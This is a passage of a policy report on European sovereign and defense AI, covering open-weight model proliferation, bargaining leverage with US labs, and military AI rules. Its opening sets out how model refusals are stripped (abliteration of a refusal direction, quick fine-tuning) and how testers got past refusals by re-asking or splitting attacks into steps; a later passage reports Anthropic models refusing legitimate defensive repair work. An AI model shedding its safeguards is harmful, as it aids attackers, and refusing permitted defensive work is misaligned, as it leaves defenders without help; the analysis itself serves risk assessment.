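One method of removing a model's refusals, called abliteration, needs no training. In 2024 researchers showed that refusal in many chat models depends largely on a single direction in the model's internal activity. An engineer runs a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, subtracts the average activity for the harmless set from the average for the harmful set, and removes the resulting direction from the weights. The model then mostly stops refusing but otherwise works much as before. Fine-tuning is almost as quick. In the same year Palisade Research, an American safety group, used it to remove the safeguards from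 Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 in 30 minutes on one processor.

An attacker often needs neither method. AISI's testers got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals by asking again. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, but it refused none of ten tasks that involved building an attack step by step. Such tasks look much like ordinary security work.

Leaving dangerous material out of the training data gives longer-lasting protection. In 2025 researchers at EleutherAI, a nonprofit laboratory, and AISI filtered material on biological threats out of the text they used to train models. The models withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on such material, although a user could still paste the missing facts into a question. Filtering is harder for hacking because the skill overlaps with good programming. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes a similar attempt by Moonshot, which measured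 the model's ability to write working attacks and reduced it before releasing the weights. The reduction will last only if restoring the skill takes more fine-tuning than a criminal can afford.

### What a European release adds

Suppose that the best open model is six months behind the frontier and the best open European model is twelve months behind. In January 2028, a closed model becomes able to break into a hospital's network without help. An open Chinese model can do the same in July 2028, and an open European model can in January 2029. If a criminal gang downloads the Chinese model in July, the European release gives the gang a second way to do what it has already been able to do for six months.

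The gang cares only about the best model it can download, so the harm from one more release is how much it shortens the best downloadable model's lag behind the frontier.

| Situation | Lag of best open model without the European release | Lag with it | What attackers gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Others publish at 6 months, Europe at 12 | 6 months | 6 months | nothing |
| Europe catches up to 4 months | 6 months | 4 months | 2 months |
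| Others stopped publishing 3 months ago | 9 months | 9 months | nothing |
| Others stopped publishing a year ago | 18 months | 12 months | 6 months |

Events in the autumn of 2026 closely matched the first row. Mistral presented Large 4 as the best open model for coding, with 41 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents. Six days later, it lost that lead when Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 65.7 percent on the same benchmark according to Kimi, Moonshot's product site. Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher on the Artificial Analysis index, by 58 to 55.

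A single lag in months hides differences between tasks. Large 4 was trained on text in more than 160 languages, including every official language of the EU, so it might write a more convincing fraudulent email in Estonian than a stronger model would, though nobody has published that comparison. If it does, the table would need a separate line for fraud in small languages.

### What would reverse the result

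The twelve-month assumption may not hold for long. On the current version of the Artificial Analysis index, Large 4 scores 26 and Mistral's previous best model scores 5. Mistral's vice president of science, Pierre Stock, said the company trained Large 4 on a 10-megawatt cluster, "a fraction of what all the competitors use". With more computing power, Mistral might improve its models further.

Public money could buy that computing. Running 4,000 processors for two months takes about 5.9 million processor-hours, which would cost about $18 million at an assumed rental price of $3 an hour, excluding staff, failed experiments and later training. Ten times as much computing would cost less than $200 million, well below the €655 million that France announced for AI in June. That much computing would not guarantee a frontier model, since skilled people and good data are also scarce. But if a European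 government paid for a model two months behind the frontier and insisted on publishing it, criminals would get its capabilities four months earlier than they would from the Chinese releases in the example.

The result would also change if both Chinese and American developers stopped publishing their models. Stock has warned customers that export controls could one day cover Chinese models. If only the Chinese developers stopped, the best open models would be American. The strongest of those, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on 3 December, so a European model a year behind would still add nothing. A narrower change is already possible. If Moonshot and its rivals keep cutting their models' hacking skills and a European developer does not, the European model could become the best open model for hacking while trailing in everything else.

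Before publishing a model, European developers can test whether it would spread dangerous capabilities. OpenAI did this before releasing its gpt-oss models in 2025, fine-tuning one to be as dangerous as possible and comparing it with open models already available to download. It found that the fine-tuned model might add a little in biology but did not advance the frontier by much. The AI Act probably obliges Mistral to assess such risks in Large 4, since the cluster would have passed the law's threshold for systemic risk in about 29 days if each processor sustained a million billion operations a second.

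Özcan and colleagues propose releasing models in tiers, with developers giving wider access as they show that a model is safe. That would suit defense ministries, because sovereignty requires a ministry to hold the weights but does not require making them available to criminals. France could finance a frontier model, install it on Intradef and the Asgard supercomputer, and decide later whether to publish the weights.

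### Stolen weights

A developer that keeps its weights on its own servers has a few places to guard, while a model on an army's own machines may sit in a ministry, several headquarters, a contractor's laboratory and some vehicles. If fifty sites each have an independent 1 percent chance of losing a copy in a year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 40 percent. At two bytes per parameter, Large 4 takes up two terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. In 2024, researchers at RAND, an American think tank, advised developers to keep all copies of sensitive weights on a small number of closely watched systems, which is hard to do while running a model at every headquarters.

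In January 2024 the weights of an unpublished Mistral model appeared online, and the company's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked them. The leak did little harm because Mistral had built the model on Meta's Llama 2, whose weights were already public.

The same reasoning limits the harm from most thefts today. A thief who copies an open Mistral model from a French server gets a file that anyone can download, and one who copies a licensed Mistral model probably gets something weaker than Kimi K3.1 Pro. The main loss would be whatever the ministry added, since a model fine-tuned on secret reports may reveal them. Such a leak would be serious for France but would not make anyone else's AI more capable. Theft would become a way for frontier capabilities to spread if Europe had a closed frontier model and put copies of it at dozens of military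 sites.

### Imitation and people who change jobs

Developers distill the strongest model they can reach, and so far that has been an American one. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The French AI and Digital Council interpreted Washington's June order as an attempt to stop such copying. Mistral's published models are easier to distill because anyone can run them and collect as many answers as they like, but a Chinese laboratory with a better model of its own has little reason to distill them.

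Distillation may also pass on general ability more readily than dangerous skills. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests this as a reason for Kimi K3's weak results in hacking. If Claude refuses to write an attack, a developer who copies its answers has no attack to train on. This is plausible but unproven, since Moonshot may have spent less effort on hacking.

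Staff moves have mostly brought knowledge into Europe. Mistral's founders came from Google DeepMind and Meta, and the head of France's defense AI agency had worked at Google. But staff can also take knowledge out. In 2023 the Dutch chip-machine maker ASML said that a former employee in China had taken data about its technology. Companies seldom announce such losses, so the public record is weak evidence about defense AI. EU export rules require a company to get permission before sending files on controlled technology abroad, but unlike American law, they do not treat showing the technology to a foreign colleague inside the EU as an export.

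### Drones in Ukraine

Narrow military AI has spread mainly through the war in Ukraine. In 2024 Helsing agreed to supply 4,000 HF-1 strike drones, and in February 2025 it announced another 6,000 of the newer HX-2. Germany's Quantum Systems and Portugal's Tekever have supplied reconnaissance drones.

Onboard guidance can help drones hit their targets when the enemy is jamming. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington estimated in 2025 that it raises the share of drones that hit from 10–20 percent to about 70–80 percent. At 15 percent, a unit uses almost seven drones for each hit, and at 75 percent it uses fewer than one and a half. With drones at $600 each, the cost of a hit falls from $4,000 to $800, plus the price of the guidance. These are estimates from a battlefield where both sides constantly change their jamming.

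European products have not always lived up to this. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that Stark's drone missed its target in all four attempts during trials with British and German forces. In January 2026 Bloomberg reported that Ukraine had held back further orders of the HX-2 after problems at the front, an account Helsing disputed. The 10,000 Helsing drones also equal only about 0.2 percent of the small drones Ukraine bought in 2025, and Ukrainian companies make their own guidance modules.

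Strike drones fly toward the enemy and some crash without exploding, so Russia can be expected to recover a few. Its engineers could try to read the model from the drone's chip, which is difficult if the maker has encrypted it. A model trained to recognize Russian tanks from above is of limited use to Russia, which needs one that recognizes Ukrainian vehicles. Russia could learn more from the model's weaknesses, by testing paint, netting and decoys against the captured software until it stopped recognizing a tank. The defender would then have to retrain the model and reinstall it on every drone in stock.

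Russia has found sources outside Europe for the technology in its autonomous drones. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence described a Russian strike drone, the V2U, that searches for targets autonomously. It ran on an American Nvidia module mounted on a Chinese-made board, both commercial products. Russian engineers may have learned something from European drones, but Russia did not need them to start building its own autonomous ones.

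### Export law

Sales outside Europe have been modest and mostly to friendly countries. Australia, for example, ordered reconnaissance drones from Quantum Systems in 2024. Helsing says it sells only to democracies, but this is company policy, which new owners could change.

A 2008 EU position sets the binding rules on arms exports. Each government decides on its own licenses but must assess every sale against eight criteria, including the buyer's respect for human rights, the effect on regional peace and the risk that the buyer will pass the weapon on. If one government has refused a sale, any other that wants to approve an essentially identical one within three years must consult it first, but may then approve the sale anyway. A company with factories in two countries therefore has some room to choose where to apply for a license. The criteria cover the buyer and the likely use of the weapon,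 but leave each government to decide whether more autonomous targeting software deserves more caution.

A separate EU regulation of 2021 covers dual-use goods, meaning civilian products with military uses. Governments list the items that need a license, and they can also stop unlisted items that might serve a weapons program or an army under embargo. The Commission's 2025 version of the list includes advanced processors but not AI model weights. It also exempts software and technology that a company has made available to everyone without limits on passing it on.

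A French company could therefore publish a general-purpose model worldwide without a license, but would need one to sell a single friendly army a copy it had adapted to run a missile battery. The stricter treatment is right for a missile battery. For hacking, the published model could do more damage because it is available to everyone, and export law barely restricts it.

### One more developer

Some safety advocates argue that every additional developer near the frontier raises the risk, whatever its nationality. If five companies each had an independent 10 percent chance of publishing a dangerous model in a given year, the chance that at least one did would be 41 percent. A sixth such company would raise it to 47 percent. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Henry Papadatos of the French nonprofit SaferAI says the industry "shouldn't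 open-source dangerous capabilities", because attackers adapt faster than defenders. For example, a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt.

Clem Delangue, who heads Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, replies that open models also help defenders. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into his company's servers during a test. According to Nolan, Anthropic's models refused much of the repair work because of their safeguards, so the staff turned to an open Chinese model from Z.ai. Papadatos considers the defensive benefit overstated. The episode still shows that defenders sometimes need a model that will not refuse them. An open European model would give European defenders one without the doubts about Chinese models.

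The calculation with six companies assumes that they are all equally close to the frontier. A European developer a year behind is unlikely to be the first to publish anything dangerous. Judging by the evidence of 2026, it adds far less than six points to the risk, and Chinese releases lead the open field. The argument for restraint would be much stronger if a European model took that lead in hacking or biology, even for a few months. One release moved Mistral's best score from 5 to 26, so a government that waits for proof of such a lead may get it only after the weights are public.

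## Up to December 2026: has Europe gained a say over frontier AI?

Arthur Mensch told the French parliament that Europe should aim to have something to bargain with, an argument many supporters of sovereign AI share. On this view, even a second-rate European model is worth paying for if it makes the US government hesitate before cutting Europe off, or leads American developers to offer better terms.

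### A bargain and its fallbacks

Economists have a simple model for this. Two parties can make a deal, and each has a fallback, which is what it would have if they failed to agree. The gain from the deal is its total value minus the value of the two fallbacks. In the simplest version, each party gets the value of its fallback plus half of the gain.

Suppose a deal giving European governments dependable access to American frontier models is worth 100 to the two sides together. If the talks fail, Europe has a fallback worth 10 and the United States gets nothing. The gain from a deal is 90, so if the two sides split it equally, Europe ends up with 10 + 45 = 55. If Europe's fallback were worth 40, the gain would be only 60, but Europe would end up with 40 + 30 = 70.

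| Europe's fallback | American fallback | Europe gets | The United States gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 55 | 45 |
| 40 | 0 | 70 | 30 |
| 10 | −20 | 65 | 35 |
| 10 | 30 | 40 | 60 |

In the third row, a breakdown hurts the United States, for example because the Netherlands stops shipping chipmaking machines. In the last row, American laboratories can easily sell the same computing time to other customers, so losing Europe hurts them less. The numbers are invented, and an even split is probably generous to Europe, because the side that can hold out longer usually gets more.

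### What defense AI adds to Europe's fallback

A fallback is the best alternative available, whoever made it. Suppose a European cyber command wants Mythos 5, Anthropic's model for finding software flaws. If a downloaded Chinese model would give it 30 of the 100 points and Mistral's best model would give it 15, its fallback is 30 with or without Mistral. Mistral's model improves the fallback only for a ministry that refuses Chinese weights. If that ministry had no other option, Mistral's model would raise its fallback from 0 to 15 and its share of the points from 50 to 57.5. In practice the improvement would be smaller, because the ministry could also download American open weights.

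In the November hacking tests on practice websites, the best Chinese open model nearly matched Claude Opus 5, while Mistral Large 4 did far worse. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* argues that open-weight models limit what frontier laboratories can charge, and compares the Chinese MiniMax M2.5, at $1.15 per million output tokens, with Claude Opus 4.6, at $25. But a low price doesn't help a customer whose access a government has cut off, and closed models remain far ahead on the hardest hacking tasks.

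Most European defense AI is narrow software for drones and sensors, which gives Washington no reason to release Mythos sooner. It does strengthen Europe's position in negotiations with Palantir, because a ministry that can get about 80 percent of what it needs from a German or French supplier can hold out for a lower price or the right to inspect the code. But this influence over one contractor's product gives the ministry no say in how OpenAI or Anthropic builds and releases a model.

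### How the EU got Mythos

Anthropic began sharing Mythos with a small group of American organizations in the spring of 2026. In *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe*, Shamir (2026) puts the EU about two months behind them. The June order then cut off foreign users, and the arrangement for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, stopped before it had properly begun.

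The Next Web reported on 25 June that Brussels was discussing access with the White House rather than with Anthropic. Britain had also sought access, but when Downing Street asked for an exemption, it was told there was "zero chance". Some of the earliest users did better than the Europeans, who were still waiting for access. *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Dragos and Cisco, both American companies, kept an older preview version of the model.

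Five days after the report on the talks, the US Commerce Department withdrew its license requirement. European pressure may have helped, but Washington had stronger reasons, including the harm to American customers, a pending lawsuit and Anthropic's new safeguard. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also met President Trump at the G7 summit, and Trump later said he no longer saw the company as a threat to national security.

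ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, gained access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 in September. The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) reported that Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier announced the access and credited "constructive engagement" with the company. OpenAI had already given the agency its latest models, including GPT-6 Astra. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) measured a three-month delay from the June release to selected partners, while BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) counted five months of negotiation.

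ENISA's right to test a frontier model is weak evidence of European leverage. Anthropic had been discussing access for the agency before the June order, so the September arrangement mostly restored an existing offer. ENISA is a civilian agency, and there is no sign that a European alternative, military or otherwise, persuaded either company. It is also unclear what the agency may do with its findings, for instance whether it can ask Anthropic to change anything before a release.

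### A model maker, data centers and Dutch machines

Mistral is the most visible European asset. *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that investors valued it at €21 billion in September and that it plans to increase its computing capacity sixfold within a year. Its usefulness to a government in a negotiation is less certain, because no government owns it. *Mistral boss calls for European unity in AI race* (Tech.eu, 2026) quotes Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, on AI in general: "This is not a state project." France can buy from Mistral and praise it, but it cannot promise Washington anything about what Mistral will publish.

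Shamir, an analyst at RAND Europe, considers data centers more important. American laboratories are short of computing power. In March 2026 Anthropic tightened limits for paying users at busy hours, and by May it had agreed to pay its competitor xAI $1.25 billion a month to rent capacity. Shamir argues that if Europe could supply land, power and permits quickly, the laboratories would have reasons to treat it as a partner. Forethought, a research organization that studies the effects of very advanced AI, suggests an explicit deal in which Europe provides secure data centers in return for guaranteed access to the companies' AI. It expects the companies to welcome this because a base abroad would strengthen their position against their own government.

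One reader of Shamir's article replied that the June order applied to foreigners inside American laboratories, wherever the servers were. Washington exerts control through the company's duty to obey American law, which applies wherever the company operates. So Europe could host all of a laboratory's machines and still lose access to the models running on them.

The reply is correct about the legal power. Hosting data centers could still discourage the government from using that power by making the consequences worse, as in the third row of the table. But this may not be enough, because the government accepted serious disruption in June, when its order took the models away from Americans too. The laboratory also bears the losses, while officials make the decision. Forethought's own proposal for a later stage suggests how much it would take to bind those officials, since it would give allies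 a way to disable American data centers if access ended.

In *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding* (2026), the competition economist Cristina Caffarra argues that Europe would be worse off if it hosted American computing and built its factories' AI on American models. She asks who would control the combined system once a manufacturer had handed over its data and know-how, and she expects the model owner to take most of the value. Her opponents answer that the laboratories would need the factories just as much. Either outcome is possible in the bargaining model. Integration would make a breakdown more damaging for both sides, and the side that could replace the other faster would gain. A laboratory with customers on every continent can probably lose a German carmaker more easily than the carmaker can lose the model that runs its production line.

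Dutch chipmaking machines are Europe's strongest asset by far, because neither the United States nor Taiwan can make the best AI chips without ASML's lithography machines. But Europe would find it difficult to use them as a threat. If Europe cut off exports, machines already in factories would keep printing chips, so the shortage would build slowly. ASML also depends on American suppliers, and its subsidiary in San Diego makes the light sources, so Washington could retaliate against the company directly. Washington could also withhold military intelligence, as it did from Ukraine in March 2025.

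Forethought argues that the threat works only if Europe has an alternative to the United States, and sees China as the only one. Middle powers, its term for countries such as Britain, Japan and the EU states, would have to be willing to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead of to the United States. Forethought admits that this is far outside what politicians would now discuss. It is close to unthinkable for European defense ministries, because they are rearming against Russia and China is Russia's largest trading partner.

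### The market, the law and the testers

The National's *Don't be a spectator* (2026) reports that between 70 and 80 percent of Europeans use American AI models. The companies want to keep those customers, which has already given the EU some influence. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI preparedness* notes that OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic all signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which sets out how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act. The Commission can also fine developers. This is the clearest case of Europeans shaping what frontier developers do, and it does not depend on defense AI, which the Act excludes.

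Market power gives leverage over companies, but a government made the decision in June. Shamir points out that the United States let Nvidia sell chips to China for a time because the Chinese market mattered so much. The reader who objected to his data-center argument noted that this only delayed the controls.

Testing is mainly a British strength. The AI Security Institute in London tests leading models jointly with its American counterpart, and Anthropic extended Mythos to Britain before the EU. This was probably because such testers give a laboratory an outside check by people cleared to see dangerous results, which it cannot easily buy. The White House still flatly refused Britain an exemption in June, as it did everyone else. Expertise in testing seems to help a country get access to a model sooner, but to have little influence on Washington's decisions about who may keep using it.

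ENISA's access gives the EU a chance to build the same skill. In September, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said the EU would work with Canada, Britain and others on model evaluation, verification and early warning (Soares and Jahangir, 2026, *What Von der Leyen’s State of the Union Means*).

### A frontier laboratory or better applications

In her State of the Union speech of 16 September 2026, von der Leyen said Europe did not need to develop the frontier technology to draw "the greatest value from it". A year earlier she had stressed that "European AI is crucial for our independence", according to Heise's *Resilience 2.0*. The Commission is still funding large data centers for European computing, but she stopped presenting a leading model as necessary.

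Max Junestrand, who runs Legora, a Swedish company that makes AI tools for lawyers, went further and called a European frontier laboratory wishful thinking. He thinks Europe should treat the models as an input and lead the world in applications. Legora runs entirely on models it buys from American laboratories and was in talks to raise money at a valuation of about $8.5 billion (Stanciuc, 2026, *Legora's CEO says a European frontier lab is wishful thinking*). Two weeks later, Junestrand dismissed software sovereignty as "kind of an excuse" for companies too timid to compete globally (Constantin, 2026, *Legora’s Max Junestrand says sovereignty belongs in energy, not apps*).

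Mensch answered on 15 October with an essay titled "Build or surrender". He argued that Europe had already left the internet's platforms to others and now pays American cloud and software providers more than €260 billion a year. The owner of a closed model, he argued, sets the price, the permitted uses and the versions on offer, and even with open models the publisher decides on the next release. "Dependence on others, even on their openness, is still dependence," he wrote. Jarek Kutylowski, who heads the German translation company DeepL, agreed and said Europe needed the whole chain. He said software firms now spend part of their budgets on models instead of salaries, and that this money goes abroad if the models are American.

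Cornelißen (2026), in *Mistral-Chef*, accepts most of this but applies the same argument to Mistral. He argues that for a company in Cologne, a model from Paris is as foreign as one from San Francisco, though the different legal system is a real advantage. When Mistral presented Large 4 on 6 October, it promised the weights by the end of the month but did not name a license, so its users also had to wait for a supplier's decision. Cornelißen prefers to ask what it would cost to leave a supplier, and recommends that buyers write an exit into their contracts and keep a tested replacement ready.

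Junestrand gains if governments spend their money on applications, and Mensch gains if they spend it on models. European customers had repeatedly waited longer than American ones for new models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and Junestrand, against his own interest, told Politico that this of course put them at a disadvantage. He therefore agrees with Mensch that dependence hurts Europe, but disagrees about whether Europe can afford to end it.

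Europe's present level of spending appears too low to give it a say over frontier AI. SPRIND, Germany's agency for breakthrough innovation, is running a competition to find up to three European frontier laboratories, with ten teams receiving 24 months of support from July 2026. Its budget is €125 million, about what Europeans pay American cloud and software companies every four hours, by Mensch's figure.

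| Amount | Purpose | Source |
|---|---|---|
| €125 million | SPRIND's support for ten new laboratories over two years | SPRIND |
| €1 billion each | what up to three winners should be ready to raise in late 2028 | SPRIND |
| €1.2 billion | Mistral's investment in Swedish data centers | Tech.eu |
| €10 billion | public money behind up to seven European "AI gigafactories" | The National |
| $15 billion a year | Anthropic's rent for capacity at one xAI site | Shamir |
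| $125 billion | Meta's capital spending in 2026 | Shamir |

The whole public contribution to the gigafactories would cover about nine months of Anthropic's rent at one site, though private investors are also meant to contribute. Money does not guarantee a good model either. Meta will spend more this year than Germany's defense budget, but Shamir notes that its models still trail those of OpenAI and Anthropic.

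Timing is as much of a problem. On 30 November, Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026) reported the estimate in its title from an EU envoy, which would end the period between late 2027 and spring 2028. SPRIND will choose its winners a few months after that. The54's *Europe cannot sleep through the AI revolution* (2026), an open letter from European entrepreneurs and scientists, warns that anything the EU leaves out of its 2028–2034 budget will not exist before 2035.

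Some economists doubt that Europe should compete to build frontier models. Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, argues that distillation and falling computing costs make models converge quickly, so nobody can dominate for long and Europe should concentrate on using AI in its industry. Relying on that convergence is reasonable for a carmaker but riskier for a cyber command. Nicole Lemke of the think tank interface warns that expertise builds on itself. A country that stops training models will after some years lack people who can judge other countries' models.

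In the bargaining model, a European laboratory a year behind the frontier is mainly useful as insurance, in case Chinese developers stop publishing their models and Washington closes access to American ones at the same time. That risk justifies keeping the capacity to build a model in an emergency, but not promising voters a European rival to Anthropic by 2028.

Defense rarely comes up in this dispute. *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026), which a group of experts wrote to help Europe build agency in AI, lists military AI among the subjects it leaves out.

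### Bargaining as a group

Several countries have something that American AI needs. *The Future's Not Set* summarizes a proposal by Judith Dada, published in The Economist after the June order, for a coalition that would pool Dutch lithography, South Korean memory chips, Japanese chipmaking equipment, Canadian and Norwegian energy, German industrial data and British security expertise. Each asset is fragile alone because Washington can retaliate against a single country, but together they might be strong enough to secure access.

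*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, from Oxford, proposes that such countries pool their computing power and train competitive frontier models together. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* more modestly suggests sharing whatever needs scale, leaving each country in control of its applications, and requiring members to buy from one another in regulated fields such as transport, health care and security. Shamir cites the merger of Germany's Aleph Alpha with Canada's Cohere as a small start, and the Eurofighter jet as a model for joint purchasing. The Eurofighter is a mixed example, because Germany held up a British sale of the jet.

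A coalition is hard to hold together because Washington can gain by offering one member a better deal to leave. Suppose five countries, acting as one, raise their joint result from 55 to 70 points, a gain of three each. If their threat needs all five, Washington can offer one of them five points to drop out and still save ten of the 15 it would have conceded. Privileged access to the next model would be enough. The January 2025 chip rule, which put EU members in different tiers, had created the same kind of division without any bargaining.

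In June, governments behaved as the model predicts. Britain asked for an exemption for itself, Brussels negotiated for the EU, and Macron proposed access for "trusted partners". They made no joint demand or threat. Shamir observes that the existing channels between these countries are limited, and suggests starting with shared testing methods and incident reports. This would build habits of cooperation without requiring any country to risk a quarrel with Washington.

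### Whether another developer would help a pause

In the same September speech, von der Leyen called for Europe to "pace the frontier" and announced that the EU would bring the leading American laboratories together to discuss the risks of more advanced models. Europe can evidently join that discussion without a frontier laboratory of its own. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, welcomed her directness but said Brussels still lacked clear limits, independent evaluation and a plan in case nobody could show that a system remained under human control.

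If the United States and China agreed to stop developing stronger models for six months, a European laboratory twelve months behind could keep working and halve its lag. Both governments would therefore insist that Europe join, and Europe could ask for something in return, such as guaranteed access to existing models. Having a serious developer would give Europe a say in the agreement, but it would also mean that one more government could block the agreement by refusing to join.

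That government would have a national company to protect. In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for general-purpose models in the AI Act, partly out of concern for Mistral and Aleph Alpha. After testing its first nuclear bomb in 1960, France declined to sign the 1963 test-ban treaty and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty only in 1992. The superpowers concluded both treaties without France, which suggests that one more developer weakens and slows an agreement but does not necessarily prevent it.

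*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, starts with the United States and China on its governing council and keeps membership small so that the council can react quickly. Other states could join if they had significant power or specific leverage over AI development. The Netherlands would arguably qualify already, because an agreement that limits computing power needs control over chipmaking machines, and the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced ones. Europe's best claim to a seat therefore depends on ASML, and building a frontier model would add little to it.

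Verification is the hardest part of any such agreement. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) treats as a key issue whether states could check compliance and would accept the necessary monitoring. Sovereign defense AI makes verification harder because inspectors would want to know what runs on every large cluster, and defense ministries would be least willing to open classified machines such as France's Asgard. Asgard is too small to matter today, but a frontier model trained for the armed forces on secret hardware would be close to the worst case for inspectors.

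The Centre for Future Generations proposes that Europe instead act as a broker that supplies verification tools such as hardware tracking. A Europe without a frontier laboratory would have less to gain from what its inspectors saw, so the United States and China might trust it more. But the inspectors would need to understand how developers train frontier models, and people learn that mostly by training them. Forethought sees potential for middle powers to press for a slowdown, but advises them against developing their own frontier models because it thinks catching up would be too hard. It also warns that more competitors can drive a race, and that even persuading middle powers to take AI seriously might speed it up.

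These effects are all small while Mistral is as far behind the frontier as it is now. They would grow if a European laboratory came within a few months of the leaders. An agreement would then be easier to reach if the laboratory's government had already promised to join a pause and to let inspectors into its clusters. If the government funded the laboratory before making those promises, the company, its investors and probably a defense ministry would argue against them.

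## Up to December 2026: have safety standards for military AI split apart?

Defense ministries write most of the safety rules for the AI on their machines, and they would be the least willing to let treaty inspectors examine those machines. American, British and French rules already differed before Europe began funding independence in defense AI, so only changes since 2025 would be evidence of a split. The largest of these came from the United States in the first half of 2026.

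### What the Pentagon changed

The main American rule is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and testers must try each system under realistic conditions. Senior officials review most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, but not missiles that home in on a target an operator has chosen. The deputy secretary can waive the review if the military need is urgent.

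On 9 January 2026 the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now also calls itself, issued an AI strategy that puts speed first. In it, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He listed testing and certification among the areas where officials must remove "blockers", and set up a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. He wanted the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, and gave officials 180 days to start putting "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services.

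The memo's public text mentions neither Directive 3000.09 nor human judgment, so Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) goes too far in arguing that the memo apparently removed the requirement for human judgment. The waiver board is a better reason for concern. The directive is department policy, not a statute, so on a plain reading the board could waive the directive's testing and review duties. The contract language has a similar effect, since it rules out only what the law forbids, and the Pentagon can rewrite its own policies.

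The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, requires agencies to make sure that no company can, without the government's approval, block, degrade or materially change an AI system that American forces depend on. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against this policy, with exceptions lasting at most a year. The US government was demanding from American developers the same protection against a kill switch that European ministries want, a week before it used export law to cut Europeans off.

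NSPM-11 requires AI to be reliable and controllable, keeps commanders accountable, and orders standard testing methods within 120 days, though officials need to publish them only "where appropriate". But it also rescinded a 2024 Biden administration memorandum and its guidance, which had listed forbidden uses of AI and minimum safeguards for risky ones.

Trump gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update Directive 3000.09, and in early December the 2023 text still appeared to be the public version. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that this text has no specific testing protocols for AI, so an update could tighten the rules as well as loosen them.

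Congress may limit the Pentagon's discretion over military AI. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defense bill on 10 June that would write the directive's review process into law, so the waiver board could not waive it. Operators would have to be able to stop a system, and the system would have to record how it chose its targets. The draft would also ban AI from any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. It would give the testing work to an office whose budget the Pentagon wants to cut by two-thirds.

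### One drone under four sets of rules

Suppose an operator sends a strike drone after a tank and jamming cuts the radio link. If the software only keeps the drone on that tank, the drone works much like a homing missile. If the drone loses the tank, searches the area and picks another, it has selected a target without the operator. That makes it an autonomous weapon under Directive 3000.09, so senior officials have to review it unless somebody waives the review.

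In Britain the drone would fall under the UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936. It requires "meaningful human control", which the ministry achieves through whatever human involvement suits the situation. The project team must document where a person exercises control and who is accountable, and review both if the drone's use changes. The team also rates the ethical risk. Projects with the two highest ratings go to one of the ministry's most senior civil servants or, in exceptional cases, to ministers.

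France relies on a distinction that its defense ethics committee, an advisory body, drew in 2021. The committee rejected weapons that act outside the chain of command or can change their own rules of operation. It accepted weapons to which a commander delegates some tasks, such as identifying a target, within limits the commander has set. Germany has published nothing as detailed as the British directive. In their coalition agreement, the parties of its previous government rejected lethal weapons wholly beyond human control. At the United Nations, Germany and France have argued for banning such weapons and regulating other weapons with autonomous functions.

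All four countries could probably field the drone if a commander had limited the area, the time and the type of target. They would differ mostly in who had to approve it. The Cove, an Australian Army website, compares the official phrases, and NATO's "appropriate levels of judgment and care" is closer to the American wording than to the British. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) argues that neither "meaningful control" nor "appropriate judgment" comes with a way to measure it, so the choice of phrase makes little difference.

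| | Control over force | Testing before use | Response to AI failures | Who audits | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | "appropriate" human judgment | realistic tests; senior review, which officials can waive | Senate draft would create a central record | Pentagon test office, Congress | binds the forces |
| Britain | "meaningful" human control | tests inside and outside the intended conditions, again after updates | unsafe system leaves service until reviewed | the ministry itself, with yearly statements | binds the ministry, with room for adjustment |
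| France | commander controls delegated tasks | defense AI agency can certify products | no public AI rule | the same agency | agency's powers bind, ethics opinion does not |
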